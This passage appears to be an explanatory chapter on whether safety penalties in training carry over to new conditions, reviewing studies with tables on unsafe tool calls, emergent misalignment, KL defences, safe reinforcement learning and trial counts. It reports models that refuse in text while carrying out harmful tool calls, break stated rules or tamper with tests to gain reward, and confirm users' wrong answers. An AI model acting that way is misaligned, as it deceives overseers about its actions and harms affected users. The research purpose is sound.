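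Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured this gap request by request. They wrote 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and in versions that gave the model tools for tasks such as making wire transfers or retrieving patient records. They used twenty fixed rules to flag forbidden tool calls, such as those that bypassed a required approval. The middle column below covers all the system prompts they tried, and the last two columns compare a neutral system prompt with one that contained safety reminders.

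| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal | Neutral prompt | Safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Tool access may not explain the whole gap between versions, because the tool prompts also named specific tools. Gupta and colleagues tested released models without examining how their developers had trained them, so the results don't help decide whether to put a safety penalty in the loss or in the reward.

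A model can even refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call in the same response. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found such cases in all six models they tested. They still counted 219 when the system prompt included safety reminders. A test that checks only the text would record each one as a success.

Safe behaviour can also depend on a prompt that was present throughout training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used GRPO, with a safety signal in the reward, to train a model that had a guardrail in its prompt. The model reached a mean training reward of 0.855, the highest of three methods, but when the researchers removed the guardrail for the final test, it was no safer than before training. The other two methods earned less reward in training but improved more on the test.

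### A reward penalty that carried over

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) found safe behaviour that did extend to new tasks. Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on simulated workflows in which breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any permitted approach. For example, the model could complete more work by exceeding its limit on calls to an outside service. One version of the model received only the task reward, while the other also lost 1 point if it broke a rule at any time in the session.

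Shen then took models trained on resource limits and tested them on 32 unseen tasks of another kind, in which the evidence required for approval changed during the work. The model trained on task reward alone completed the work without a violation in 53.1% of attempts, compared with 89.1% for the model trained with the penalty. Both did all the required work, so the penalised model did not avoid violations by doing less. Its behaviour also changed when the instructions granted wider permissions, which suggests that it had learned more than a general reluctance to use resources.

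The training and test tasks still had a lot in common, since both involved tools and had instructions that stated the rules. This may explain why the behaviour carried over here but not from chat to agentic tasks in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. But the two studies also used different models and safety signals, so comparing them cannot show whether task similarity was the reason.

### Narrow training that spreads

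*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on everyday questions. Here the new training causes the harm, and the designer adds a safety term to limit it.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers. One defence added a KL divergence from the original model to the loss, with a weight of 0.1. Another, LDIFS, added the squared distance between the two models' activations. A third mixed in 5% of harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models found them much less probable than an aligned model did. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to the training data:

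| Training data | No defence | KL term | Activation distance | Chosen harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% | 0.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% | 1.3% |

The KL term reduced misalignment by 90% to 92%, although it used only the harmful training examples. The activation term was also in the loss and used the same examples, but had almost no effect. Putting a safety term in the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work on new questions. Each figure comes from a single run, and the results depended heavily on the chosen weights.

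The KL term protected the model partly by making it learn less. With the term, harmful answers to questions like those in the insecure-code data fell from 52% to 26%. The term also stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators, on which ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but it did not hinder the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues also tried a KL term with GRPO, but in that experiment they measured only mathematics accuracy, which fell from 90.7% to 87.7%.

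A designer can instead compute the KL term on separate examples of good behaviour. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues did this with about 300 examples while training Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. The KL term in the loss preserved good behaviour on other topics better than training directly on the same examples did. Direct training made general behaviour slightly worse unless the researchers gave those examples extra weight.

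In their second experiment, the protection did not extend far beyond the kind of examples chosen. They trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which users proposed only correct answers. The model learned to agree with users and then confirmed wrong answers too, including some about capital cities and medicine. Of the kinds of corrective data they tried, only examples about greatest common divisors kept the model from confirming wrong answers to greatest-common-divisor questions. Results varied considerably across six seeds.

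A model can also do well on general questions but misbehave when the prompt contains a particular cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a model trained on just 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, even though the questions had nothing to do with code.

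Training on harmless examples after the insecure code reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. After 10,000 harmless examples, the misalignment rate was close to zero on standard questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. These experiments used ordinary supervised training with no safety term, and Dubiński and colleagues did not study KL terms. It is still unknown whether the KL results above would hold with cues like the coding prompt.

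### Later training without the penalty

Developers often train a model further after its safety training, and the later objective may lack the safety term. In the one-parameter tampering example, removing the penalty restores the original gradient, $0.6\,p(1-p)$, which is always positive, so tampering eventually returns. The rarer tampering was when the penalty was removed, the longer this takes. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the tampering rate takes about 180 steps to rise from 1% to 50%, but about 1,700 steps to reach 50% from 0.1%.

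A short test can therefore be misleading. After 100 steps, the two rates would be only 2.4% and 0.11%, and the second model would appear to have kept its safe behaviour. In real training, tampering may also return suddenly, because nothing reinforces it until a tampered attempt appears in a batch.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) tested a KL term in the loss as a defence against emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues report, in a one-sentence summary without rates, that the term suppressed the broad misbehaviour but that misalignment spread after only minimal further training without it. Soligo and colleagues also found that general misalignment is more stable than misalignment confined to one topic and requires smaller parameter changes. This fits the result, because the KL term can block general misalignment, the easier solution, only while it stays in the loss.

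*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports a similar reversal in small simulated learners, which first learned to avoid violations and then trained in a sandbox. One network's violation probability stayed at or below 0.0001 when the sandbox phase also replayed the earlier situations, but rose to 1.0 with every seed without the replay. Some learners that began with the unsafe sandbox training still committed violations about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations of the safer training.

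Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found much more durable results. The study trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness, on multi-step tasks with simulated tools. The safety signal was thus part of a preference loss. Plaut measured how much of the improvement survived as

$$\frac{S_{\text{safety, then help}}-S_{\text{help only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{help only}}},$$

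where each $S$ is an average safety score on tasks held out from training. The result was 84%. To make sure the models hadn't just learned one evaluator's preferences, Plaut had each model scored by an evaluator that had not supplied its training data.

Two features of the design made the safe behaviour more likely to persist. DPO penalises distance from a reference model, and the second stage used the safety-trained model as its reference, so the later training still discouraged large departures from safe behaviour. The helpfulness scores also had almost no correlation with safety in the training data, so the second stage put little direct pressure on the model to act unsafely.

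Later training that rewards a shortcut is a harder test, even if only some of the tasks reward it. In one of Shen's experiments, 25% of the training tasks rewarded breaking a rule. After 128 updates on task reward alone, the model committed violations that increased its reward in 97.9% of attempts on one of these tasks.

The share of an improvement that persists can also be high even when harm has increased by a large factor. Suppose the coding assistant tampers in 40% of attempts without a penalty, 2% after training with one, and 10% after further training. Then $(40-10)/(40-2)$, or 79%, of the improvement persists, although tampering is five times as common as it was before the further training.

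### Changed patients, layouts and budgets

When the environment changes, a policy can cause harm by repeating actions that used to be safe. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a diabetes simulator, where a policy recommends insulin doses and meals. They trained each policy on a single simulated patient and tested it on others whose bodies responded differently to insulin, in episodes lasting seven days instead of one. In training, the policies had to keep blood glucose in the healthy range at least 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5.

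These are the results for four of the eight algorithms:

| Algorithm | How the cost entered training | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | Subtracted from the reward | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adaptive multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Adaptive multiplier | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
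| CPO | Constraint on each policy update | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |

All four met both requirements on the training patient and missed both on new patients. Tessler and colleagues' method, RCPO, lost slightly less time in range than PPO-Lagrangian, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The study had no version with a differentiable safety term in the loss. Because the patients and episode length changed together, the results don't show how much each contributed to the failures.

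A policy can be unsafe even if its performance drops only slightly under new conditions. PCPO, another of the eight algorithms, did slightly better on new patients than on its training patient, but it had kept the training patient in range only 37% of the time.

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that predicted blood glucose and discouraged risky recommendations. The filter raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 14 points to 93% for type 2 patients with insulin pumps. For those without pumps, the gain was only 4.5 points, and glucose levels became more variable.

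Average cost can hide violations when conditions vary. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested simulated robots on new layouts and speed limits, with a different cost budget in each deployment. Their method, A-Lag, applies a multiplier while the policy runs, making actions with high predicted cost less likely. Its training imitates recorded behaviour, with no safety penalty in the loss or the reward. They compared it with Safe AD, a similar policy without the multiplier:

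| Robot and method | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes | Average excess over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | About 20 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | About 13 | 2.0 |
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | About 6 | 2.2 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | About 12 | 2.2 |

A-Lag had the lower average cost on both robots, but on HalfCheetah it exceeded the cost limit more often. On Ant it exceeded the limit about half as often but by twice as much, so the average excess was the same. A designer should report both how often the policy exceeds its limit and by how much, since a rare large violation may matter more than several small ones.

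### A procedure for testing

The following steps cover all three kinds of failure:

1. Before training, choose the test conditions, define a violation and set an acceptable rate. For the coding assistant, the held-out inputs could include repositories with unfamiliar layouts, and a changed environment could include a build command that overwrites test files. Some inputs should combine cues from training with unrelated tasks, because general questions missed the cue-dependent misbehaviour in GPT-4o. Keep all of these cases out of training and tuning.
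2. Train a control with the penalty weight set to zero and everything else the same, including the KL term and the number of steps. *TherapyGym* (2026), a study of therapy chatbots trained with GRPO, shows the value of this comparison. Setting the reward penalty to zero raised the rate of safety violations from 13% to 43%. That comparison did not test new conditions, but the same control can serve there too.
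3. Test the original model, the control and the penalised model under both the training conditions and the held-out ones. Measure actions as well as text, and include the harmless tasks used to check for collapse.
4. Continue training the penalised model with the safety term removed, and test it at regular checkpoints. Run this for at least as long as the control took to learn the unsafe behaviour, and longer if violations start out very rare. Train a second copy with the term still in place, to separate the effect of removing it from the effect of extra training. If a KL term remains, record which model it uses as its reference.
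5. To compare placements, tune a loss term and a reward penalty until they give similar violation rates and task performance in training, instead of giving them equal weights. Then run the held-out tests and the continued training on both.

### How many trials to run

A test with no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

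$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Some comparisons in Shen's experiments used 48 attempts, and one used 36 attempts on nine cases in which the original model had shown no violations. With so few attempts, the original model's true violation rate could have been several per cent even where it showed no violations. That makes little difference if the rate after training is very high, but it matters if the rate has risen only slightly.

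Even 300 trials can miss a rare failure. At the 0.41% rate that Dubiński and colleagues measured with the coding prompt, 300 trials would produce no failures about 29% of the time. The upper bound rises to about 1.6% with one failure in 300 trials and about 2.6% with three.

Comparing two models can take many more trials. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 trials per model, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference as large as the one in Shen's test, between 53.1% and 89.1%, would take only about 20 trials per model.

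The formula assumes independent trials. Thirty responses to each of ten prompts are not equivalent to 300 separate prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Gupta and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related prompts when they calculated their margins of error. The bound also applies only to the model and conditions in the test. To learn whether the training method reliably produces safe models, a designer has to repeat the training with several seeds and test each model separately.
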